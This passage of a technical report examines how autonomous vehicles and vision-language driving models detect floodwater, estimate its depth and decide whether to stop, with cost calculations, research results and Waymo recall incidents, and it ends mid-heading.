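Some tests support the idea that broad pretraining gives models common sense about hazards. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, Fuad and Qian (2026) showed 13,485 images to Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model from Meta, and asked whether each one depicted flooding. Without extra training, the model answered about 80 percent correctly. It rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a quarter of the floods. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) with 11,664 of the images, it made five mistakes on the other 1,821. The images came from a general flood-detection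 collection, so the result doesn't show how well the model would recognise water 50 m ahead of a car.

A little extra training also helped with other hazards. For *INSIGHT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general model on driving images from a set of only 1,000. People had marked and explained one hazard in each image. The fine-tuned model located hazards better than the other vision-language models in the study. On *DriveAction* (2025), a set of questions about driving decisions, every model tested chose best when given both visual and language information about the scene and worst when given neither.

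### Ways to connect the model to a car

Engineers can build a driving policy on the pretrained model by training it further to produce a path as well as text, which makes it a vision-language-action model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examines four of these models. All four output a path for the next few seconds, but they differ in how the text feeds into it. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with codes for short movements, so the written reasoning is direct input to the path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a one-sentence reason, and a separate network generates the path from the language model's internal state. ORION gives its planner a numerical summary instead of the text.

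Any such model can be too slow for driving because it produces text one token at a time. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured about 25 seconds per image for a model with 7 billion parameters on a powerful graphics card. They cut this to about half a second by compressing the model and using faster software, but a car at 40 mph still travels 9 m in that time.

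The model can instead run more slowly and make suggestions while a conventional planner keeps driving. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) mentions two designs of this kind. DriveVLM-Dual joins a vision-language branch to a conventional driving system, and in FASIONAD a fast and a slow system exchange scores and feedback. Waymo uses a broadly similar arrangement, with a vision-language model alongside a faster sensor network. A model in this role can only suggest a manoeuvre or influence a choice, so the planner could receive a warning about water and still give it too little weight. At 40 mph, the car also travels 18 m during each second of delay.

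Runwal and colleagues propose using a model for the narrower task of monitoring, in which it would label the scene "normal" or "anomaly" once or twice a second. If it detects an anomaly with high confidence, a fail-safe system would take over the car. At one check per second, the car may travel 18 m before the next check starts, 9 m while the model runs and 9 m before the brakes act. Braking takes another 40 m, so the model has to recognise the water from about 76 m away, compared with 49 m for a system that detects it instantly.

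A one-word answer also doesn't tell the fail-safe system what to avoid, which is the information it needs most. In Atlanta, a Waymo that was pulling over for safety drove into a flooded parking lot. A monitor that reported only "anomaly" would not have prevented that, because the report would not have identified water as the hazard. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that a monitor needs information about the abilities and limits of its particular vehicle. For floods, that would include the depth at which the car floats.

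Compressing a monitor can cause damage that is easy to miss. When Runwal and colleagues stored the model's weights in a different 4-bit format, it detected only 10.6 percent of anomalies in video, although it had performed competitively on still images.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that evaluates the car's action as well as the scene. A model processes the start of a video and chooses whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with what the car did. It would have flagged the Waymo for only slowing at the flood in San Antonio if the model had chosen "stop", but not if the model had chosen "slow". With "slow", it would not have flagged even a car that continued at full speed, because the comparison treats continuing and slowing as interchangeable.

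This monitor judged 83 percent of 235 computer-generated clips correctly. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which is the kind of error a car makes when it drives into a flood. The researchers' list of 112 scenarios includes a flooded road based on Waymo's recall, but the scores combine many kinds of scene, so they don't show how the monitor did on floods. The median clip took 46.9 seconds to process. A car at 40 mph would travel more than 800 m in that time, so the method is currently better suited to reviewing drives afterwards.

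Finally, a vision-language model can label training data and so pass its knowledge to a smaller and faster network. Its own speed hardly matters then, because it sends nothing to the controls. However, the labelling often starts with what the driver did and works backwards to a reason. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts the driver's action from the recording, then prompts vision-language models for the reason that fits it best. A training question in *Impromptu VLA* (2025) gives the decision, "decelerate and go straight", and the sample explanation cites a wet road.

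Most motorists drove through the flooded road near Nowra, and a labeller of this kind would have to explain why that was right. A network trained on those labels could learn to produce fluent reasons for entering floodwater. A labeller that first assessed whether the driver had acted safely would make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

### Estimating flood depth from a street image

Fuad and Qian also trained Llama 3.2 Vision to estimate water depth. Real photographs rarely come with exact depths, so they rendered flooded streets in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. The images show seven types of vehicle in sunshine, afternoon light, rain and darkness, with water from 0 to 40 cm deep. The prompt gives the tyre's height and the vehicle's ground clearance, and the model works out the depth from the waterline. For example, if a car's tyre is 63 cm high and water covers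 the bottom third, the water is 21 cm deep.

One version, trained on about 610,000 of these images, gave the following results on rendered test images:

| True depth | Average error | Estimates within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 cm | 0.18 cm | 99.1% |
| 11–20 cm | 0.31 cm | 98.2% |
| 21–30 cm | 0.54 cm | 96.8% |
| 31–40 cm | 0.97 cm | 93.7% |

The overall average error was 0.40 cm, though Fuad and Qian elsewhere give 0.80 cm for the same version. The error grows with depth because the water starts to hide the wheels. In the deepest water, the model underestimated the depth more often than it overestimated it, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake.

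Pretraining alone helped much less with estimating depth than with recognising floods. Before fine-tuning, the best of seven prompts gave an average error of 14 cm. If the depths were spread evenly from 0 to 40 cm, always answering "20 cm" would give an error of only about 10 cm. Three prompts, including one with an instruction to reason step by step, produced nearly the same answer for every image and errors of 38 to 39 cm. A vague prompt produced no usable numbers. In a separate trial with 1,000 images, the model's error without fine-tuning was only 4.28 cm, so its performance evidently depended heavily on the set-up.

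The prompts barely changed the model's focus on the vehicle and waterline, but their wording affected how it estimated depth from them. In another experiment, Fuad and Qian used only the network layers that gave the lowest error in each condition. A simple prompt then worked better in shallow water, and a step-by-step prompt worked better beyond about 27 to 30 cm. Because they chose the layers after measuring the errors, these results look better than they would be in use.

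Larger models have done better when given extra information. Fuad and Qian cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 Vision, without special training, estimated water depth from flood photographs with an average error of 25 cm. Another system gave GPT-4o the sizes of common street objects and had an average error of 8.17 cm. The studies used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that estimating depth depends largely on knowing the sizes of objects.

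Fuad and Qian then looked for depth information inside the network. They trained a linear formula to predict the depth from the activity at each of the eight layers where image information enters the language model. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Before fine-tuning, R² was below zero at all eight layers. After fine-tuning, it was still −0.36 at layer 18 but rose to 0.51 at layer 23 and stayed between 0.51 and 0.56 in the later layers they tested.

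So fine-tuning seems to have created an internal depth estimate that did not exist before, or at least one that a linear formula could not have extracted. This is uncertain because the probe used only 480 images. Training only layers 3 and 13, which had looked least useful, gave an error of 6.07 cm, compared with 3.53 cm for six more promising layers. That agrees with the probe, but the six layers may also have done better because they had three times as many parameters to adjust.

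Several limits would stop a robotaxi from relying on this model:

- The tests on real photographs used only three levels: no flood, up to about 30 cm, and deeper. The best version classified 98.6 percent of 3,034 images correctly, but this doesn't show that it can tell 35 cm from 80 cm.
- The training images stop at 40 cm, just short of the 43 cm at which the 2,200 kg car in the box model floats.
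- The model needs another vehicle standing in the water as a ruler. A robotaxi that reaches an empty flooded road first has none.
- At 50 m, 5 cm of water covers only about two rows of pixels in the camera with 1,200 rows. Centimetre accuracy is out of reach at that distance.
- It works on single images, which can't directly show how fast the water is moving, and it needs more computing power than cars typically carry.

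Fuad and Qian's accuracy figures for the final, slimmer versions are also partly projections from early training when the depth steps are fine. The study is still good evidence that a vision-language model can learn to judge depth, but it doesn't connect the estimate to a car's controls.

### Whether the stated reason moves the car

When a driving model writes "the road is flooded, so I will stop", the sentence helps a passenger only if the car stops, even though the model appears to pass most of the tests of knowing at once. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested the link between what a model writes and how it drives by training versions of the same model with different information missing. The scores below are for planning three seconds ahead. The open-loop score compares the model's planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from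 letting the model drive a simulated car.

| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, the car's motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The car's motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version without images did as well as the full one. A car usually keeps moving for the next three seconds as it did for the last few, so its recent motion is enough for a good average score. A version without images can't stop for a flood, but the score doesn't show this. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores hardly changed, at 92.39 and 92.17.

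Other driving models do use their cameras. When Manalu and colleagues blanked the camera images, the paths of their four models moved by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The researchers then kept the images and edited the models' own reasoning. They might change "stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a sentence saying that the path is clear. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

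effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

For Alpamayo-1.5, this effect was between 0.48 and 0.64 m, or 14 to 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Replacing ORION's decision with its opposite changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA's path moved by less than 4 cm when the researchers negated its decision but by 45 to 67 cm when they deleted the text, so the presence of text mattered more than most of its content.

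These shifts look small compared with the change needed to stop for a flood. Five seconds after starting to brake from 40 mph, a car that stops is about 49 m behind where it would be if it had driven on. The largest average shift in the end of a path was 2.1 m, from rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision. But the averages include slow scenes and sideways manoeuvres, so they don't rule out a much stronger response to an instruction to stop on a fast road.

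Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their paths. When AutoVLA's reasoning specified a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. Some mismatches may come from small nudges within a curving lane, where the bend determines which side the path ends on.

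In the two tests, AutoVLA's words usually matched its path but hardly influenced it, perhaps because the words and the path both followed from the same images and route instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's words did influence its path, though they often didn't match it. So if a car announced a flood and stopped, the announcement might not have caused the stop.

The models' written reasoning did respond to the scene. When the researchers erased an object that a model had given as its reason, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it, but the new path did not always follow the new reasoning. Training may strengthen the connection between reasoning and path. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 plus reinforcement learning, and its path responded more to all three kinds of change in meaning.

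A broader comparison found little relation between how accurately models answered questions about driving scenes and how well they planned a path. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about why a car behaved as it did and what would change if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on these questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. With only 13 models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

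Training a model to drive may also make it lose some of what it learned earlier. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they were built on and found losses of 2 to 34 percentage points. Alpamayo-1.5 lost the most and scored 36.9 percent, worse than guessing. Some of that loss is probably because the model became less able to answer in the required format, since unreadable answers counted as wrong. Two driving models built on the same general model differed by 9 points, which the researchers attribute to the rewards used in training. If they are right, developers can teach a model to drive while preserving most of what it knew.

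### Looking at the road or answering from habit

A model can also give the right answer about a hazard without using the image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They then added fog, rain or snow to the same clear scene and asked again. The models changed their answers in only 13 to 39 percent of cases.

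That range is hard to interpret by itself because some answers should stay the same, such as stopping at a red light in the rain. The errors on clear days are more informative. One model, Moondream, answered 80 percent of questions correctly at night but only 37 percent on clear days, when it kept recommending unnecessary precautions. Some models also justified their answers by citing wet roads that were not in the image.

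*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on clean images, corrupted images and text alone. According to Gangisetty and colleagues' summary, the models gave plausible driving answers even without an image. A model that does this would advise caution at a flood and seem to understand the danger, but it might give the same advice at a puddle. If cars followed that advice, more of them would block roads because of shallow water, as a Waymo did on a busy road in Austin.

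Murky floodwater calls for a different skill, because a car that can't see the bottom needs to recognise that the image doesn't show the depth, rather than guess. Nguyen (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this skill with pairs of scenes in which the fact was the same but only one scene showed enough to establish it. The best model without special training answered 67 percent of questions correctly when the evidence was strong. A model answered the clear case, declined the unclear one and identified all the relevant evidence in only 22 percent of pairs.

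Measurements could make a driving model's advice less generic. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), which deals with potholes, points out that few driving models tie their language to measured properties of a specific hazard. On a flooded road, a warning that the water is 40 cm deep and the car floats at 43 cm would give a better reason to stop than a warning that the road is wet.

### Tests that include water

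As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that shows a flooded road to a language-based driving model and checks both its reasoning and its path. The nearest tests cover parts of the problem. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) uses a model to grade how wet a highway is, with "flooded" as one of the grades. In a single example, the model made a hasty judgement when given a simple prompt, but a step-by-step prompt led it to use the spray behind passing vehicles and reach the right answer. That spray is absent when no other vehicle is moving.

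*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests how well models name the main hazard in images of roads in Bangladesh, rate its severity and recommend a response, but no car acts on the recommendation. The FRED dataset from Malone and colleagues tests only detection.

Manalu and colleagues' method would suit floods well. Researchers could add deep water to a video of a dry road, keep the car's speed and route the same, and check whether the reasoning mentions the water and whether the path stops before it. They could then change "flooded" to "dry" in the reasoning. If the car then drove on, that would show that the written reasoning controls the path.

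If the car still stopped, pretraining might be helping without the stated reasoning. A network can use what it learned about floods to shape its path directly, just as a person can brake before putting the danger into words. So the weak effect of stated reasoning doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing from the driving. But it does mean that developers have to test the path itself, because a sensible sentence about floodwater isn't evidence that the car will stop.

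## How a detected flood becomes a decision to stop, slow down or drive on

A driving system usually has to choose how to respond to water on the road before it has determined how deep the water is. Programmers can explicitly code its planner to weigh each possible outcome by how likely and how bad it is. An end-to-end network may contain no such calculation, but its choices still imply a trade-off between the risk of driving into deep water and the risk of stopping for a puddle.

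### The stop-or-go calculation

Let p be the probability that the water is too deep to cross. The simplest sensible rule is to stop when

p × cost of entering deep water > cost of stopping

The threshold for p is therefore the harm from stopping divided by the harm from entering. The harm values here are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose the harm is 1,000 for entering deep water and 5 for stopping on a quiet street, mostly from the delay. The car should then stop whenever p is above 0.5 percent. Stopping in a fast lane may cause a collision from behind, so suppose its harm is 50. The threshold then rises to 5 percent. A car that estimates p at 2 percent would stop on the quiet street but not in the fast lane.

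The car can also slow down and keep going. Suppose that slowing costs 4, and that the planner rates driving slowly into deep water at 600 instead of 1,000 because a slow car doesn't aquaplane. With p at 2 percent, the expected costs are:

| Action | Quiet street | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on at speed | 20 | 20 |
| Slow down and drive through | 16 | 16 |
| Stop | 5 | 50 |

Slowing has the lowest expected penalty on the fast road when p is between 1 percent and about 7.7 percent, but it never does on the quiet street. A planner using these penalties would slow without stopping, and only on faster roads. Waymo described the defect the same way in the recall report that NHTSA published.

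The 600 for slow entry is probably the least realistic number, because slowing down doesn't help a car that floats. If slow entry also costs 1,000, slowing and driving through costs 24, which is worse than driving on at speed. Slowing then makes sense only if the car can gather more information before it reaches the water. The costs should also depend on who is in the car. With a passenger, entering deep water might cost 10,000, and the threshold on the fast road would fall to 0.5 percent.

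The planner also needs a realistic value for p, which it can't get from a depth estimate alone because p also depends on how large the estimate's errors tend to be. Suppose the system's best estimate is 0.20 m and it counts anything over 0.30 m as deep. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, p is about 2 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.10 m, as it might be in murky water, p is about 16 percent and the car should stop even on the fast road.

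### Why Waymo's cars may have slowed without stopping

Waymo's filing gives no cause for the flood defect, so a high penalty for stopping is only one possible explanation. An earlier recall shows that the software in Waymo's cars can give too much weight to the drawbacks of standing still. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars correctly stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The cars had software to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it sometimes classed a stopped car as being in the way and moved it.

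The construction-zone recall is more ambiguous, because Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the zones, or both. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on the construction-zone and school-bus recalls, but its descriptions of those defects included an explanation, unlike its description of the flood defect.

Waymo said that the flood problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways", according to Traffic Technology Today. This could be because the software heavily penalises stopping on fast roads, or because the cars detect the water too late. If a car recognised deep water from 30 m away and began braking half a second later at 4 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 21 m from 25 mph, but from 40 mph it would reach the water at about 28 mph. A limited detection range would affect every car,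 which fits a fleet-wide recall. The wording of the filing is slight evidence against late detection, because a car that was braking as hard as it reasonably could would probably not have "proceeded at reduced speed".

A poor depth estimate could also have caused the defect. Fuad and Qian write that current vehicle perception systems mostly can't detect standing water or estimate its depth. The first claim is too broad for Waymo, whose car detected the water in San Antonio, but the second may be true. On fast roads, cars have to judge depth from further away, which makes the estimate worse, so this fault would also grow with speed. It would also help explain the trouble in a flooded Atlanta parking lot, where the danger of stopping in fast traffic can't have been a factor.

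Finally, the driving policy may have learned only to slow down for water on a fast road. *'My Car Is Driving In the Middle Of It'* (Samuels, 2025) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said, four months before the San Antonio incident, that the cars could detect a flooded road in advance, stop before deep water and turn around. So the cars presumably could stop for water in some cases, but may have done so only at low speeds.

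Onboard logs could distinguish between these explanations, which call for different repairs:

| Explanation | What the logs would show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping seemed too costly | Early detection, a high p, and a stopping path that the planner rejected | Change the costs |
| Late detection | Water first marked when the car was too close to stop | Detect water from further away, or drive more slowly in heavy rain |
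| Poor depth estimate | Early detection, but an estimate far below the real depth | Improve the estimate, or treat unknown depth as deep |
| Untrained response | Early detection and a reasonable depth, but no stopping path among the options | Train on floods where the right path ends in a stop |

More than one of these explanations may be true. For example, a car that detects water late has to brake harder to stop, which raises the risk of being hit from behind and makes stopping a worse option.

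### The cost of false alarms

Lowering the threshold for stopping would keep more cars out of floods but also cause more needless stops. *Driving Through Ghosts*, a 2020 paper on imitation learning, describes false positives as the main failure of perception systems tuned to miss almost nothing. Designers accept these errors because a planner can't respond to an object that the perception system doesn't detect. *Driving Through Ghosts* proposes giving the driving policy the probability of each detection, so that it can learn when to rely on the perception system.

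The braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It brakes as a last resort when something suddenly enters the car's path, and it usually waits for several sensor scans to agree. In trials with crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 1.12 percent of 71,497 harmless cases but missed 24.2 percent of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have prevented.

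Suppose a flood detector had the same error rates and one in 1,000 patches of water it encountered was deep. Over 1,000 patches, it would stop needlessly about 11 times and catch 0.76 deep floods on average, so 15 out of 16 stops would be false alarms. With the invented costs for a fast road, the needless stops would cost about 560 and the detector would prevent about 760 in damage, so it would be just worth having. If only one patch in 2,000 were deep, the needless stops would cost more than the damage prevented. On a quiet street, where a stop costs 5, the detector would be worth having in both cases.

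A planner can avoid some of these errors by delaying a firm decision. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) deals with phantom objects, which a car's sensors may detect briefly and then lose. A conventional planner either ignores the phantom or brakes for it, and may reverse that decision when the phantom disappears. The proposed planner adjusts the car's path according to the probability that the object is real, while keeping a safe evasive manoeuvre available. With possible floodwater, a car could slow down early and keep enough room to stop before the water.

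A separate monitor might catch some hazards that the planner overlooks. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal activity of an end-to-end planner. At a low false-alarm rate, the monitor caught a smaller share of collisions with objects the planner had missed than of other collisions, but the planner's activity did contain some information about those missed objects. It might also contain information about water that the planner misses, though the experiment was about collisions.

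### Slowing, rerouting, reversing and pulling over

Slowing down can give a car time to gather more information. The car can plan for this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which assigns probabilities to what the car can't observe and accounts for how each action would change the information available to the car. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, says that this kind of planning matters in driving because a purely reactive controller may not anticipate danger early enough.

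In the fast-road example, suppose slowing carries a penalty of 4 and lets the car see how deep the water is while it can still stop. The car then stops only in the 2 percent of cases where the water is deep, so the expected penalty is 4 + 0.02 × 50 = 5. That is much lower than the 20 for driving on or the 50 for stopping immediately. Even if the closer look missed a quarter of the deep floods, the expected penalty would be about 10.

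This works only if the car is slow enough to act on what it learns. If it can judge depth only from 10 m away, it must have slowed to about 16 mph by that point. In murky water the closer look may reveal nothing, so p stays the same and the car still has to decide whether to stop. On highways, too, a planner has to match the car's speed to the range of its sensors. *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty* (2018) describes a planner that trades average speed against sudden changes in acceleration, depending on that range.

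POMDP calculations grow quickly as they cover more actions and more time, so developers often limit them to a few actions and a short period. At a flood, a system that plans only three seconds ahead might account for the drawbacks of braking but not for the car floating ten seconds later.

Rerouting avoids the water, but it is possible only if there is a junction before the flood and another dry road. According to Samuels, Waymos share data so that when one car detects a flood, others nearby can avoid it. In a citywide storm the alternative roads may flood too, as they apparently did during Frazer's long ride across San Francisco.

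To reverse or turn round, a car needs space and a clear view of the traffic behind, which it may not have on a fast road. At Oyster Point Marina, near San Francisco, a Waymo with a passenger entered a flooded parking lot, made a three-point turn and drove itself out. A car already in the water has to reverse or turn round before its tyres lose their grip.

To pull over safely, a car needs somewhere dry to stop. Many roads slope down from the middle to drain rain towards the kerb, so pulling over can take a car into deeper water. A safe place may also flood after the car stops. If water 10 cm deep rises by 1 cm a minute, after 33 minutes it reaches 43 cm, which is enough to float the car in the box model. A stopped car therefore has to keep monitoring the water and be ready to move again.

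Stopping in the lane can put other people at risk. On Oak Street in San Francisco, drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around a stopped Waymo, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Barmann reports that several Waymos had apparently stalled there. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders in a flood. The risk of stopping therefore depends partly on how many other cars stop, which a planner leaves out if it considers only its own car.

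### Asking a remote human

Waymo's remote staff respond when a car requests help, but they don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). So if a car's software treats an impassable flood as passable, the car may never request help. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention any request for help in San Antonio.

A car on a fast road also can't keep driving while it waits for a remote worker to answer. The median delay between the car and Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way, and a car at 40 mph travels about 5 m during the round trip. If the worker then takes ten seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels another 180 m. It therefore has to stop, or nearly stop, before asking, so remote help is more useful for getting out of trouble than for avoiding it.

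The remote worker sees the same murky water through the car's cameras and may misjudge it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on remote assistance from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The seven companies in the report had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

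At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's staff can prompt a car to move at 2 mph, while Tesla's can drive one remotely at up to 10 mph (techyes, 2026). Even at 2 mph, a car could back out of 50 m of water in about a minute, but getting it moving can take much longer. During the November storm, three specialists needed half an hour to move Amy Gutierrez's Waymo into the right lane of Fell Street in San Francisco, according to the *Chronicle* report quoted by Slashdot.

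Many cars may need help at once in a flood. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 300 cars in one city each needed five minutes of help at the same time, all 70 staff would take more than 20 minutes to help them all. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from more than 1,500 Waymos overwhelmed the company's systems. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

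Storms can also interrupt a car's connection to remote staff. Companies often design a car to pull over when it can't reach staff in time, so a car that loses contact in a flood has to find a dry place to stop by itself.

### Learning costs from data with few bad outcomes

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy choices, such as those of the drivers at Nowra, without giving it explicit penalties. Engineers could instead try to estimate the penalty for crossing from what happened to each car afterwards, but disasters may be too rare for this to work. Suppose that one crossing in 100,000 ends in a disaster with a penalty of 1,000,000. The average penalty for crossing is then 10, twice the penalty for stopping on a quiet street, so the car should stop. But 10,000 recorded crossings have about a 90 percent chance of including no disaster, and a policy trained on those outcomes would then learn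 that crossing carries no penalty.

Developers can add the missing penalty through reinforcement learning. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested how a learned policy handles unreliable perception in the CARLA simulator. The policy had to drive 150 m along a straight road behind cars that braked periodically. It could only accelerate or brake, and it received a reward for finishing quickly and a penalty for a collision. The researchers sometimes removed other vehicles from the image the policy used.

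A policy trained with these errors drove defensively. When the researchers also gave it a signal showing which vehicles were missing, it generally finished faster while still allowing for the risk. This suggests a learned policy could be more cautious at murky water than at a clear puddle without slowing down everywhere. But the signal in the experiment was always correct, whereas a real car has to estimate how uncertain its depth reading is. The policy could also learn from simulated collisions, and recorded driving contains little experience of that kind for floods.

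A flood penalty has an effect only if water can disable cars in the simulator. *Path Planning in Physically Viable World Models* (2026) simulates a truck that loses speed in floodwater and can't finish a crossing it could make on a dry road. A policy could learn from such failures without anyone driving a real truck into a flood.

Reinforcement learning directly from sensor data is still unstable and needs a lot of practice, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026). A filter that blocks unsafe actions can reduce immediate violations, but it doesn't model how a situation develops over a longer period. The paper favours adding a world model, so that the policy can account for later consequences before it acts. That would suit floods, because a car may drive normally for several seconds after entering the water.

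Developers would still have to choose the size of the penalty. A policy that learned the invented penalties perfectly would slow down on a fast road and drive into water that had a 2 percent chance of being deep, no matter how many simulated floods it was trained on.

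## Hand-written rules: weather limits, map exclusions and stop triggers

Engineers can also keep a car out of water by writing rules instead of training it on penalties. When a rule's condition is met, the system carries out the rule's response, whatever the learned driving policy would have done. Waymo has described four flood measures that work at least partly like this. It hasn't published their thresholds, so some of the entries below are guesses at what each rule would need.

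| Rule | Input | Condition | Action | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause service | Forecasts, official alerts, other weather data | Flood risk passes a set level | Take cars off the road | The street floods before the alert |
| Remove roads from the map | Speed limits, elevation, past floods | A road is fast and likely to flood | Plan routes around it | A road that nobody listed floods |
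| Share flood reports | Another car's detection | The report is recent and lies on the route | Reroute | The first car to arrive gets no warning |
| Stop in water | The car's own sensors | The car is in water | Stop, then turn round or reverse | The car stops too deep |

### Pausing service and closing roads

The interim remedy for the flood recall combines weather limits and map exclusions. According to the report NHTSA published, Waymo restricted its cars "at times and in locations where there is an elevated risk" of meeting a flooded high-speed road. It uses weather data to set the times and the map to set the locations. The restriction doesn't depend on how well a car detects water or what its driving policy has learned, which helps explain how Waymo could apply it to the whole fleet on the day of the incident.

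A pause works only if the cars can get off the streets before the water arrives:

warning time > time to decide + time to clear the roads

If staff take 10 minutes to decide and the longest ride under way has 30 minutes left, some cars will still be on the road when a storm floods a street 25 minutes after the first alert. The company could instead order every car to stop on the nearest high ground, which is quicker but strands passengers in a storm.

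Waymo told the AJC that the official advisory in Atlanta came too late to help. The company's other weather inputs either failed to show the danger or showed it below the threshold for a pause. A lower threshold would catch more storms but leave more cars idle. If streets flood on one rainy afternoon in 30, pausing on every rainy afternoon would lose 29 afternoons of service for each one that needed a pause.

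Engineers could exclude roads from the map based on both their speed limit and the depth of water their dips can hold, for example roads with a limit of 40 mph or more and a dip deeper than 0.3 m. The San Antonio road had a limit of 40 mph, so a cut-off of 45 mph would have left it open. The flooded church parking lot in Atlanta would stay open under any rule that excludes only fast roads. Closing a fast road also sends cars onto slower streets, which may cross the same creek.

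Waymo hasn't said whether it removed roads permanently or only in wet weather. A permanent exclusion keeps cars off a listed road even if every forecast and sensor is wrong, but it may cut off homes that have no other access. An exclusion that applies only in storms doesn't work if the forecast misses the storm.

The sharing rule depends on the first car to reach the flood detecting the water. The car in San Antonio did detect it, so it could have warned others even though it drove in. But a false positive that would delay one car can close a road to the whole fleet, and someone has to decide when a report expires. It would also be risky to treat one car's safe crossing as evidence that a street is open. If a car crosses 10 cm of water and the level rises by 2 cm a minute, the water will be deep enough to float the 2,200 kg car in the box model about 17 minutes later.

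### Stopping in the water at Oyster Point

The car that entered the flooded parking lot at Oyster Point Marina in 2025 is the best example of the last rule in the table. A Waymo spokesperson told Samuels that once a car is in a flood, it has "additional triggers that will cause it to stop instead of proceeding further", and that these had stopped the car in the video.

The evidence for the triggers is mainly Waymo's own account, because the video shows the water but not what the software was doing. According to the spokesperson, the woman who made the video famous on TikTok wasn't the passenger, and the real passenger thought the car had handled the situation well. The camera angle probably exaggerated the depth of the water, which Samuels describes as almost up to the window. Car windows start about a metre up, and the Yaris in the UNSW tank floated at 0.56 m, so a car in water that deep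 is unlikely to have managed the three-point turn this one made.

This car drove into the water, so its advance detection either missed the water or rated it as shallow. The trigger acted as a backup and made up for the mistake, but how well a backup works once the car is in the water depends heavily on the car's speed.

Suppose the trigger activates at a depth of 15 cm on a road that slopes down into the flood at 5 percent, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 5 mph, it stops within 1.7 m, where the water is about 24 cm deep. From 25 mph, it needs 21 m to stop, where the water is 1.2 m deep, and it would float long before that. Drag from the water would shorten the distance and lost grip would lengthen it, but the trigger would still suit parking lots much better than fast roads. Waymo didn't say in its recall report whether a trigger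 activated in San Antonio.

### A burst water main

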